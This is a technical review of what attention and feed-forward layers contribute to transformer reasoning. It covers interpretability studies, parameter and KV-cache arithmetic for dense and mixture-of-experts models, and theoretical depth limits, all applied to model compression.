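# Attention and feed-forward layers in transformer reasoning: the evidence and what it means for compression

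## How a transformer block works and what "reasoning" means in these studies

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly every current model is a transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and the block's basic design has changed little since 2017. Attention layers copy information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs or FFNs, transform each position separately and hold most of the parameters.

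Large models are expensive to store and run, so engineers compress them by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Researchers commonly describe attention as the part of a transformer that handles reasoning and the feed-forward layers as the part that stores knowledge. If they are right, engineers could compress the feed-forward layers heavily, losing some trivia but keeping the reasoning. Whether this works depends on what the two kinds of layer do and on what "reasoning" means, which varies a good deal from paper to paper.

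### One token through a block

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (512 in the original transformer, many thousands in large models today). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. We write $h_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters a block. Here $t$ is the last position, "downtown", because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there.

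The attention layer comes first. It contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own matrices for computing a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_s = W_K h_s, \qquad v_s = W_V h_s$$

The head scores position $t$ against every position $s$ up to and including $t$ by multiplying the query with the key. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

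$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products tend to be larger in higher dimensions, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small. The restriction to $s \le t$ keeps later text from influencing earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed as the text grows. A model generating text can therefore keep them in memory (the KV cache) and reuse them for each new token.

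Each head averages the values with these weights. The output projection, which appears in code as o_proj, writes the result back to the width of the residual stream. With $r$ numbering the heads, the attention layer's output is

$$a_t = \sum_r W_O^r \sum_{s \le t} A^r_{t,s}\, v^r_s$$

Textbooks usually describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the sum above, so removing a head deletes exactly one term. In the example, a head that gives "Needle" a large weight carries information from the vector at "Needle" into the vector at "downtown".

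The model adds this output to the stream, $h'_t = h_t + a_t$, and the feed-forward layer reads the result. In most recent models it has three matrices:

$$m_t = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}} h'_t) \odot W_{\text{up}} h'_t\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, and the down matrix shrinks the result back to *d* numbers. $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The 2017 design had no gate and only two matrices. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated versions, narrowing the layer by a third to keep the parameter count equal. The gated versions predicted missing text slightly better, but Shazeer did not explain why.

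The block's output is then

$$h_t^{\text{out}} = h_t + a_t + m_t$$

and the next block starts from there. (Real models also normalize the input to each layer and encode the order of the tokens. The formulas leave both out.) After the last block, the vector at "downtown" is its original embedding plus everything that every attention and feed-forward layer has added on the way up.

Only attention moves information between positions, since the formula for $a_t$ includes positions other than $t$ and the formula for $m_t$ does not. Without any attention layers, the model would have to predict what follows "downtown" from the word "downtown" alone. It follows from the architecture, without any experiment, that a task combining two parts of a text needs attention somewhere. This doesn't show that attention does the reasoning, because working out what follows from two facts may be a separate job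 from bringing them to the same position.

### Where the common view comes from

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) note in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that researchers often associate feed-forward layers with knowledge and attention layers with reasoning. The association between feed-forward layers and knowledge has a fairly clear history, which starts with a reinterpretation of the feed-forward formula.

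Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the older two-matrix layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the input. The corresponding row of $V$ is its value. The better a key matches the input, the larger the coefficient on its value, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention. In a gated layer, the columns of the down matrix serve as the values, and the gate and up matrices together set the coefficients.

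Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer, 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, text ending in "substitutes" activated a key in the first layer, and text ending in a range of times activated one in the thirteenth.

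The results for the values were much looser. In the upper layers, a value's top predicted word matched the actual next word of the example that best matched its key at most about 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance, but in the lower ten layers the match rate was close to zero. In at least 68% of test cases, a layer's overall prediction differed from that of every memory in it. These layers largely stored records of which words follow which contexts, and they blended hundreds of these records at a time, so "memory" describes the individual records better than the combined output.

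Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts about the world. They ran the model three times on each factual prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value, to see how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

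Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the position where they are used. They then rewrote facts directly with a method called ROME, which picks one middle layer, takes the vector $k_*$ that represents the subject there, and computes a new value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer. ROME then makes the smallest change to the layer's second matrix $W$ that gives $W k_* = v_*$, measuring size in a way that limits the disturbance to other stored associations. After one such edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard editing benchmark, 99.8% of edits produced the intended answer. The approach is still in use. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a newer Google model, and edits layers 3 to 10 because the feed-forward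 layers' advantage over attention is largest there.

Both papers study recall. Neither tests a model on a task that requires an intermediate step, so they can't show that feed-forward layers play no part in reasoning, though later work has sometimes relied on them as if they could. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) cites both for the claim that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge, and for that reason examines only attention heads when looking for the components that perform logical deduction. This is a sensible way to keep a project manageable, but it can't identify a feed-forward layer that helps with deduction.

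Other authors hedge more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that attention "primarily" routes and composes information while feed-forward layers "often" transform features and retrieve facts. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same two papers and says the findings do not imply a strict separation. It distinguishes knowledge from reasoning partly by depth, placing facts in lower and middle feed-forward layers and some multi-step and arithmetic computation in the upper part of the stack. This differs from the common view and would lead to different choices about what to compress.

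### Five tasks under one name

Wang and colleagues place tasks on a continuum. At one end the model recalls information with little or no transformation, and at the other it derives something new by inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. Most benchmarks mix the two. A stricter term is useful alongside the continuum: multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through at least one intermediate result that the question does not state. Studies of transformer layers use the word "reasoning" for at least these five tasks:

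- Recall from context. The prompt contains the answer. In an example from *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), it gives the birth date of one Carl Parker Hedinger and then asks for it.
- Two-hop factual questions. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) has "The mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber is named", where the route to Pattie Mallette runs through Justin Bieber, the "bridge entity".
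- Logical deduction. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, a model that has the facts F and K, and a rule that F and K together give E, must derive E.
- Arithmetic. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, train small models on sums such as 1234567890 + 2345678901.
- Long written chains of thought. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, use a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, about how many minutes a nine-kilometre walk with a coffee stop takes. The model writes out its working before it answers 204.

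A result on one of these tasks may not hold for another. Dong and colleagues built a transformer whose attention weights are random, fixed, and do not depend on the input. It reached 100% on ten-digit addition but only 11% on recall from context with up to 30 pairs of items to search, where an ordinary transformer reached 100%. Testing only addition could have suggested that reasoning does not need learned attention.

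Recall from context is not multi-step reasoning by the stricter definition, though slightly harder recall tasks come close to it. Dong and colleagues also use a puzzle in which the model sees a string such as "adcada", goes back from the final *a* to the previous *a*, finds the *d* after it, goes back to the previous *d*, and answers with the *c* after that. They count this as in-context reasoning. The puzzle has a real intermediate result but requires no knowledge of the world, so skill at it may be weak evidence of how well a model handles the Bieber example.

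*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* poses the same two-hop question (who was born on the same day as Hedinger?) both with the dates in the prompt and with dates the model has to recall from training. If compression lowers accuracy on the recall version, the model may have lost the ability to combine two dates, or it may have lost only the dates themselves. Accuracy on that version alone can't show which happened, and this distinction is central to the common view.

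The task changes again when a model writes its steps down, because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, and later attention layers can read it. Once the model has written "Justin Bieber", for example, one two-hop question becomes two simple ones. Without written steps, even tiny problems can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question whose answer needs one of each. When they had to answer immediately, models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Newer or larger models may well do better, but a layer's role in two-hop reasoning without written steps is poor evidence about its role when the model writes them out.

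Long chains also give small errors more chances to occur. On the 2024 AIME problems, Shao and Wu measured an average of 11,892 tokens per answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason, compared with 2,421 from the model it started from. If compression added one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, at random, a ten-token answer would survive 99.9% of the time, but a chain of 11,892 tokens would survive only about 30% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for real chains, since reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes. Still, a compression method that looks harmless on short answers could do more damage on long chains.

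### What compression takes away

Four kinds of compression matter here. Pruning of single weights sets individual entries of the matrices to zero, and the fraction of zeros is the sparsity. Pruning of heads or experts removes whole units. A head is one term in the attention sum above, and an expert is one of the alternative feed-forward networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of them for each token. Layer dropping deletes an entire attention layer, feed-forward layer or block. This is possible because the residual stream only loses what the deleted part would have added, so the next layer still receives a vector of the right size. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Many of these methods first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter, so the choice of text can affect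 what the method preserves.

The evidence therefore has to cover two separate questions: where a transformer computes its reasoning, and what engineers can remove or coarsen without losing it. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism, even with good causal evidence, does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces. One reason they give is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. A layer that takes part in reasoning may therefore be expendable. Conversely, a feed-forward layer might contribute nothing to deduction and still be impossible to delete, because training has fitted every later layer to a residual stream that contains its output. Even a layer that engineers cannot remove may work well with four-bit weights.

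## Counting parameters in dense and mixture-of-experts models

The memory an engineer can save by compressing feed-forward layers depends on those layers' share of the model's parameters. The matrix sizes determine this share, which ranges from about a quarter to 98% in the models below.

### The textbook ratio and Llama-3.1-8B

In the 2017 design, the query matrices of all the heads together form one matrix of size *d* by *d*. The same goes for the keys, the values and the output projection, so an attention layer has $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward layer's two matrices expand the vector and shrink it back. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, give $4d$ as the typical inner width, which makes each matrix $4d^2$ and the layer $8d^2$. The feed-forward share of a block is then

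$$\frac{8d^2}{4d^2 + 8d^2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The number of heads doesn't matter, because more heads means narrower ones. The width *d* cancels too, so making a model wider leaves the ratio alone. (Biases and normalization weights are too few to affect any of these figures.)

Two later design changes affect the ratio. The first is the gate, which adds a third matrix and brings the feed-forward count to $3dh$ for inner width $h$. Shazeer narrowed the layer by a third, to $h = 8d/3$, which exactly offsets the extra matrix. Meta's LLaMA-7B uses nearly the same width. *GatePrune* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) lists 67 million parameters per attention layer and 135 million per feed-forward layer for this model, so the ratio is still about one to two. Later models kept the gate but widened the layer again.

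The second change is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The query and output matrices keep their size while the key and value matrices shrink. With $n_Q$ query heads and $n_{KV}$ key-value heads, the parameter formula in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) comes to this for one block:

$$P_{\text{attn}} = 2d^2 + 2d^2\,\frac{n_{KV}}{n_Q}, \qquad P_{\text{ff}} = 3dh$$

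Meta's published configuration for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with $d = 4096$, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and $h = 14{,}336$, which is $3.5d$. So

$$P_{\text{attn}} = 2(4096)^2 + 2(4096)(1024) = 41{,}943{,}040$$

$$P_{\text{ff}} = 3(4096)(14{,}336) = 176{,}160{,}768$$

The feed-forward layer therefore holds 81% of the block's parameters. Sharing the key-value heads alone would raise its share from 67% to 76%, and the wider gated layer accounts for the rest of the increase.

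The whole model also has a table that turns tokens into vectors and a matrix of the same size that turns the final vector into scores for the next token. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, these two embedding matrices are large enough to lower both shares:

| Component of Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 5.64 billion | 70% |
| Attention layers | 1.34 billion | 17% |
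| Embedding matrices | 1.05 billion | 13% |
| Total | 8.03 billion | 100% |

Deleting half of the feed-forward weights would shrink this model by 35%. Deleting every attention layer would shrink it by only 17%.

In small models, the embeddings can hold more parameters than the rest of the model. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* includes a dense model of 283 million parameters that uses a vocabulary of the same size with $d = 768$. By the same formula, embeddings make up 70% of its parameters. Feed-forward layers make up 83% of each block but only 25% of the total. Embeddings grow in proportion to $d$ and blocks in proportion to $d^2$, which may be part of what Csordás and colleagues mean when they say that the feed-forward share rises as language models get larger. Removing half the feed-forward weights can therefore shrink two models by very different fractions,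 even when their blocks have nearly the same proportions.

### Stored and active parameters

A dense model uses all its feed-forward weights for every token, though many contribute little. Csordás and colleagues trained a 47-million-parameter model with 2,053 hidden units in each feed-forward layer and found that, on average, fewer than 200 of them were non-zero for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model builds this kind of selectivity into the design, with a small router that picks a few experts for each token. This means there are two parameter counts, the total that the hardware must store and the active count that a single token uses. *Kairos* (2026) has a formula for the active count that amounts to subtracting the experts a token skips. If each token uses $k$ of the $E$ routed experts in a layer, and all the routed experts together hold $P_{\text{routed}}$ parameters, then

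$$P_{\text{active}} = P_{\text{total}} - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right) P_{\text{routed}}$$

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks down the parameter counts of two open reasoning models by component. The larger model has 114.71 billion parameters in its feed-forward layers, 0.96 billion in attention and 1.16 billion in embeddings. Attention accounts for 0.8% of the parameters and the feed-forward layers for 98%. Each token uses 4 of 128 experts, so about 3.6 billion feed-forward parameters are active. Adding attention and the output matrix gives 5.13 billion, the active count that OpenAI reports. Attention makes up 19% of that, almost the same share as in Llama-3.1-8B.

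The active parameter count depends on whether it includes the input embeddings. OpenAI leaves them out but includes the output matrix. For the 31.75-billion-parameter model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), including the input embeddings raises the active count from 3.31 to 3.75 billion. Experts hold 94% of that model's stored parameters and, with the input embeddings left out, 55% of its active ones.

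The largest open models of 2026 also keep nearly all their parameters in feed-forward layers, but attention makes up a larger share of their active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Its routed experts work on vectors of 3,584 numbers, half the width of the residual stream, and have an inner width of 3,072. Each expert therefore has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 blocks (one further block has an ordinary feed-forward layer), the total is 2.72 trillion. Each token uses 16 per block, or about 49 billion parameters. Each block also has two shared experts that run for every token, which work at the full width according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Assuming the same inner width, the shared experts, the dense layer and the projections into and out of the narrower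 space add about 18 billion. That leaves some 36 billion active parameters for attention, about a third of the active count and little more than 1% of the total.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), is similar. Each of its 61 blocks has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. By the same arithmetic, its experts hold about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion parameters but only 28 billion of the 49 billion active ones, and attention accounts for nearly all the rest. The table counts parameters in all five models by OpenAI's convention, as far as the published figures allow. The last two rows are estimates from the models' dimensions.

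| Model | Total | Feed-forward share of total | Active | Feed-forward share of active | Attention share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.03B | 70% | 7.50B | 75% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.91B | 91% | 3.61B | 66% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.83B | 98% | 5.13B | 70% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | about 97% | 49B | about 58% | about 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | about 98% | 104B | about 64% | about 35% |

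In a mixture-of-experts model like gpt-oss-120b, almost all of the possible storage savings are in the experts. Removing half of them would cut the model's size by 49%, but it would not reduce the computation per token, because the router would still choose four experts. Leaving the attention layers uncompressed would add little to the total size. Even at 16 bits per weight, they would take up less than 2 GiB, whereas the released files total 60.8 GiB with the experts stored at about four bits per weight.

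Some models have parameters outside attention, feed-forward layers and ordinary embeddings. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek (2026) reports 552 billion parameters in the model's main stack and another 196 billion in Engram, a set of lookup tables it calls a conditional memory. The input tokens alone determine which entries the model reads. If Engram takes over some of the recall that feed-forward layers do in other models, findings about feed-forward layers in those models may not apply to this one.

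### Memory for weights and memory for context

Weights are only part of what a running model keeps in memory. The KV cache holds a key and a value from every attention layer for every earlier token. With $L$ blocks, heads of dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ and $b$ bytes per number, each token adds

$$2 \cdot L \cdot n_{KV} \cdot d_{\text{head}} \cdot b = 2 \cdot 32 \cdot 8 \cdot 128 \cdot 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

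for Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, or 128 KiB. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and at that length the cache reaches 16 GiB, slightly more than the 15 GiB that the weights need. If every query head had its own key and value heads, the cache would be four times as large. Sharing them saves far more memory here than in the attention weights.

A server keeps one copy of the weights for all its users but a separate cache for each conversation, so the memory needed for long chains of thought grows with the number of conversations. The AIME answers that Shao and Wu measured averaged 11,892 tokens. At that length, each answer from Llama-3.1-8B would need about 1.5 GiB of cache, and ten at once would need nearly as much memory as the weights.

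Feed-forward layers add nothing to the cache, so deleting one saves only its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, that frees 352 MB, however long the text is. Deleting one attention layer frees 84 MB of weights, plus 4 KiB for every token in the cache. The savings are equal at 65,536 cached tokens, counted over all the conversations on the server, and above that, deleting the attention layer frees more. With weights at four bits and the cache still at 16, the break-even point falls to 16,384 tokens, because the weights take up a quarter of the memory they did at 16 bits.

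*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) counts $4d^2 + 2Td$ multiplications per token for a standard attention layer, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence. The first term comes from the weight matrices and the second from comparing the token with the others and averaging their values. A feed-forward layer only has multiplications from its weight matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the first term is the 42 million computed above, attention needs fewer multiplications than the feed-forward layer until the sequence reaches 16,384 tokens. At full context, it needs about six times as many.

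In practice, attention can become the slower part at much shorter lengths than the multiplication count predicts. Saikumar and Varghese report that attention takes twice as long as the feed-forward layer at about 3,000 tokens and three times as long by 7,000. For LLaMA-7B, the model whose layer sizes they give, the count predicts ratios of about 0.7 and 0.9. The count leaves out the softmax and the time spent moving data through memory. These omissions probably explain much of the gap, and faster attention code would narrow it.

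Some recent designs already make much of this saving. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with the text, about 1/147 of Llama-3.1-8B's figure. It stores the cache at four bits and shares it between layers, so only four of its 40 attention layers write new entries to it. Deleting any of the other 36 would save computation but would not shrink this growing cache. Every layer also keeps a small cache of the latest 128 tokens. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 attention layers use linear attention, which maintains a summary of fixed size instead of a growing list, so any further savings in cache memory would have to come from the other 24.

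### Size and function

Score differences between two sizes of the same model can suggest what each type of layer does, but parameter counts alone don't establish it. The larger gpt-oss model has six times as many feed-forward parameters as the smaller one but only one and a half times as many attention parameters. At high reasoning effort, the two score 95.8% and 92.1% on the 2024 AIME without tools. The gap is wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 80.1% against 71.5%. OpenAI describes GPQA as the more knowledge-related test and attributes the smaller model's lower score to its size. The base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash show a similar pattern, scoring 55.2% and 30.1% on a benchmark of short factual questions, and 87.5% and 86.9% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

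This would be expected if extra experts mostly store facts. But the larger gpt-oss model also has 36 blocks instead of 24, about 50% more active feed-forward parameters, and nearly ten times as much training compute. Any of these could help with either kind of task. The AIME scores at high effort are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. At low effort, where the models write shorter chains of thought, the larger one scores 56.3% on the same problems and the smaller one 42.1%. So the extra parameters, or some other difference between the models, help with mathematics, and longer chains of thought seem to make up for most of the gap.

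Parameter counts can't show which layers are responsible for reasoning, because a layer's size doesn't determine what it does. The attention layers of gpt-oss-120b hold 0.8% of its parameters, but only they can move information from one position in the text to another.

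## What theory says each kind of layer can compute

A transformer needs at least one attention layer to answer a question that combines two parts of a text. To work out how many it needs, theorists often model the positions in the text as parties in a communication protocol, each holding one piece of the text. Each attention layer is a round of messages between the parties, and the feed-forward layers are the computation each party does on its own between rounds. Many of the proofs allow unlimited computation at each position, so a task they rule out stays impossible however large the feed-forward layers are.

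### One layer cannot compose two functions

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then each mother's birthplace, and asks where Ann's mother was born. The answer is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is Ann, $g$ gives a person's mother and $f$ gives a person's birthplace. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably once *n* is large enough.

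An attention layer computes all the queries at the "Ann" position at once, using only "Ann". These queries can find the sentence that names Helen as Ann's mother. Finding Helen's birthplace requires a query about Helen, but her name is available only after the layer has finished. To find the birthplace within one layer, the heads would have to retrieve every birthplace in advance and fit them all into their output.

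The proof counts how much fits. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$ and Xavier knows $x$, and the two women can only send messages to Xavier. A head's output at Ann's position is a weighted average, which splits into their separate contributions:

$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

$F$ is the weighted sum of the values in Faye's sentences, and $F'$ is the sum of their weights. Faye therefore sends $d$ numbers and one more for each head, where $d$ is the head's dimension. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits. But there are $n^n$ possible functions $f$, and telling them all apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye's message is shorter than that, at least two different functions produce the same message. They disagree about somebody's birthplace, and if that person is Ann's mother, Xavier can only guess. Over random functions, the probability of a wrong answer is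 at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

A layer with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 heads of dimension 128, at 16-bit precision) can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only above about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and 10,000 possible birthplaces, the layer must get at least 17% of the answers wrong. Real layers probably fail with far fewer people. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets the messages use any code, whereas a weighted average is a very poor way to encode a long list.

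A second attention layer solves the problem, because its queries can depend on the first layer's output. But plain recall from context can also take two attention layers, so needing a second one isn't a sign of reasoning. Peng and colleagues note that their argument also covers a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. That token must receive the information that the question is about Einstein before it can attend to his birthplace.

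### Eight hops in five layers

One might expect *k* lookups in a row to take about *k* layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that some tasks need far fewer. Their task extends the two-hop "adcada" puzzle to *k* hops, each going back to a token's previous occurrence and on to the token after it. When *k* is a power of two, $\log_2 k + 2$ layers are enough, with one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the text. For eight hops:

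| Attention layer | What each position knows afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | The token just before it |
| 2 | Where one hop leads |
| 3 | Where two hops lead |
| 4 | Where four hops lead |
| 5 | Where eight hops lead, and the token there |

In layer 2, each position attends to the latest token whose predecessor matches its own token, and stores that token's location as a pointer. From layer 3 on, each position attends to the location in its pointer and copies the pointer stored there, so the number of hops a pointer covers doubles with each layer. This works because all the positions build their pointers at the same time, including the many whose pointers turn out not to be needed.

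Sanford and colleagues also argue that narrow models need depth of order $\log k$, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing. Their results assume that the model uses numbers with about $\log N$ bits for a text of $N$ tokens, and that its width is much smaller than $N$. Without the limit on width, one position could collect the entire text in a single layer and compute the answer by itself.

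The doubling trick fails if the route depends on something that the early positions cannot know. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, built such a task out of *L* functions. The function to apply last comes first in the text, and part of the input to each later lookup appears only at the very end. Since positions can't read ahead, the early ones have no way to prepare shortcuts. A small model with $L+1$ layers can do the task, but one with $L$ layers cannot unless

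$$Hdp > n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. This was the first such limit for models with several layers that needed no unproved conjecture. It has no practical force at present sizes. For two layers and 131,072 tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.05, while a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has $Hdp = 65{,}536$.

The main limit in these results is the number of successive attention layers. More heads or a wider model let each layer carry more information, but only another layer lets a query depend on an earlier answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention layers, enough in principle for $2^{30}$ hops by the doubling trick, which is far more than its context could contain. So if removing a few of them damages its reasoning, the cause is how training distributed the computation across layers, which these theorems don't cover.

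### Where the division blurs

In theory, attention can compute what feed-forward layers compute. In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris (2023) proved that one attention head can replace each hidden unit of an older, ungated feed-forward layer. The head attends only to its own position, with score 0, and a constant extra token, with score $-z$. The softmax then gives its own position the weight $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The head multiplies this weight by the value $z$ to get $z\,\sigma(z)$, which is exactly the SiLU function that many feed-forward layers use. Attention heads can also approximate other common activation functions.

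The replacement would add 6,400 heads to each block of GPT-2 XL, which now has 25 per block. The number of weights would hardly change, because each new head needs only the two vectors that the hidden unit it replaces already had. The same computation can therefore be written as either feed-forward or attention. The distinction between the two mostly holds, though, because the new heads don't use information from other tokens and feed-forward layers can't replace ordinary attention heads.

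Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, seem to point the other way. They studied attention layers stacked without feed-forward layers and without the residual connections that add each layer's output to the stream. Every output is then a weighted average over positions, and repeated averaging makes all the positions alike. Let $\text{res}(X)$ be what remains of the matrix of position vectors after subtracting the single vector that best fits them all. After $L$ layers,

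$$\|\text{res}(X^L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights. If the bracket equals 1 and the differences start at 0.1, they are at most $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The matrix approaches rank one, meaning that every position holds the same vector. The collapse is this fast because similar positions also produce similar attention weights, so each layer averages more evenly than the one before.

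Feed-forward layers slow rank collapse by amplifying the differences that remain. Residual connections matter more, because they give the input a path that skips every layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas find that attention with residual connections doesn't collapse in practice, even without feed-forward layers. Huben and Morris also rely on these connections. Dropping layers to compress a model leaves the connections in place, so rank collapse is a poor reason to expect a model to fail when it loses some feed-forward layers, though it may still fail for other reasons.

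### Written steps as extra depth

A model that writes out its steps can get past the limit on depth, because each written token goes through all the layers again. Theorists usually describe the limit with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and each gate can take a majority vote over any number of wires. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what is known for models whose numbers have about $\log n$ bits on an input of length $n$:

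- With no written steps, or with about $\log n$ of them, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.
- With a number of steps that grows as a power of $n$, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. This result is for a variant of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a model stays within TC⁰ if it writes only a fixed number of steps, and that adding feed-forward layers doesn't take it outside TC⁰ either. Most researchers believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Chen, Peng and Wu's result doesn't depend on the answer. A single-layer model that writes *L* steps can do their task, but a model with *L* layers and no written steps cannot unless it is very wide.

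Writing out intermediate tokens adds depth more slowly than stacking layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least *k* written tokens to follow *k* hops, unless it is very wide, whereas each extra layer in a deep model doubles the number of hops it can follow. Some problems need long chains of written tokens at any fixed depth. For models whose attention heads each read a single position, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists parity, multiplication and finding a median as problems where the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

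*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the depth account on a task equivalent to combining rotations of an icosahedron. An icosahedron has 60 rotations, and the model reads a list of them and names the single rotation that has the same overall effect. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rotation were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Other models had to answer without notes, although in training they saw the correct running result at every position. Models with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110.

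Larger reasoning models also depend on their chains. Replacing the finished chain with filler lowered the scores of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. These results are weaker evidence about depth than those from the rotation task, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on MATH-500, and the models may depend on their chains simply because they learned to work that way.

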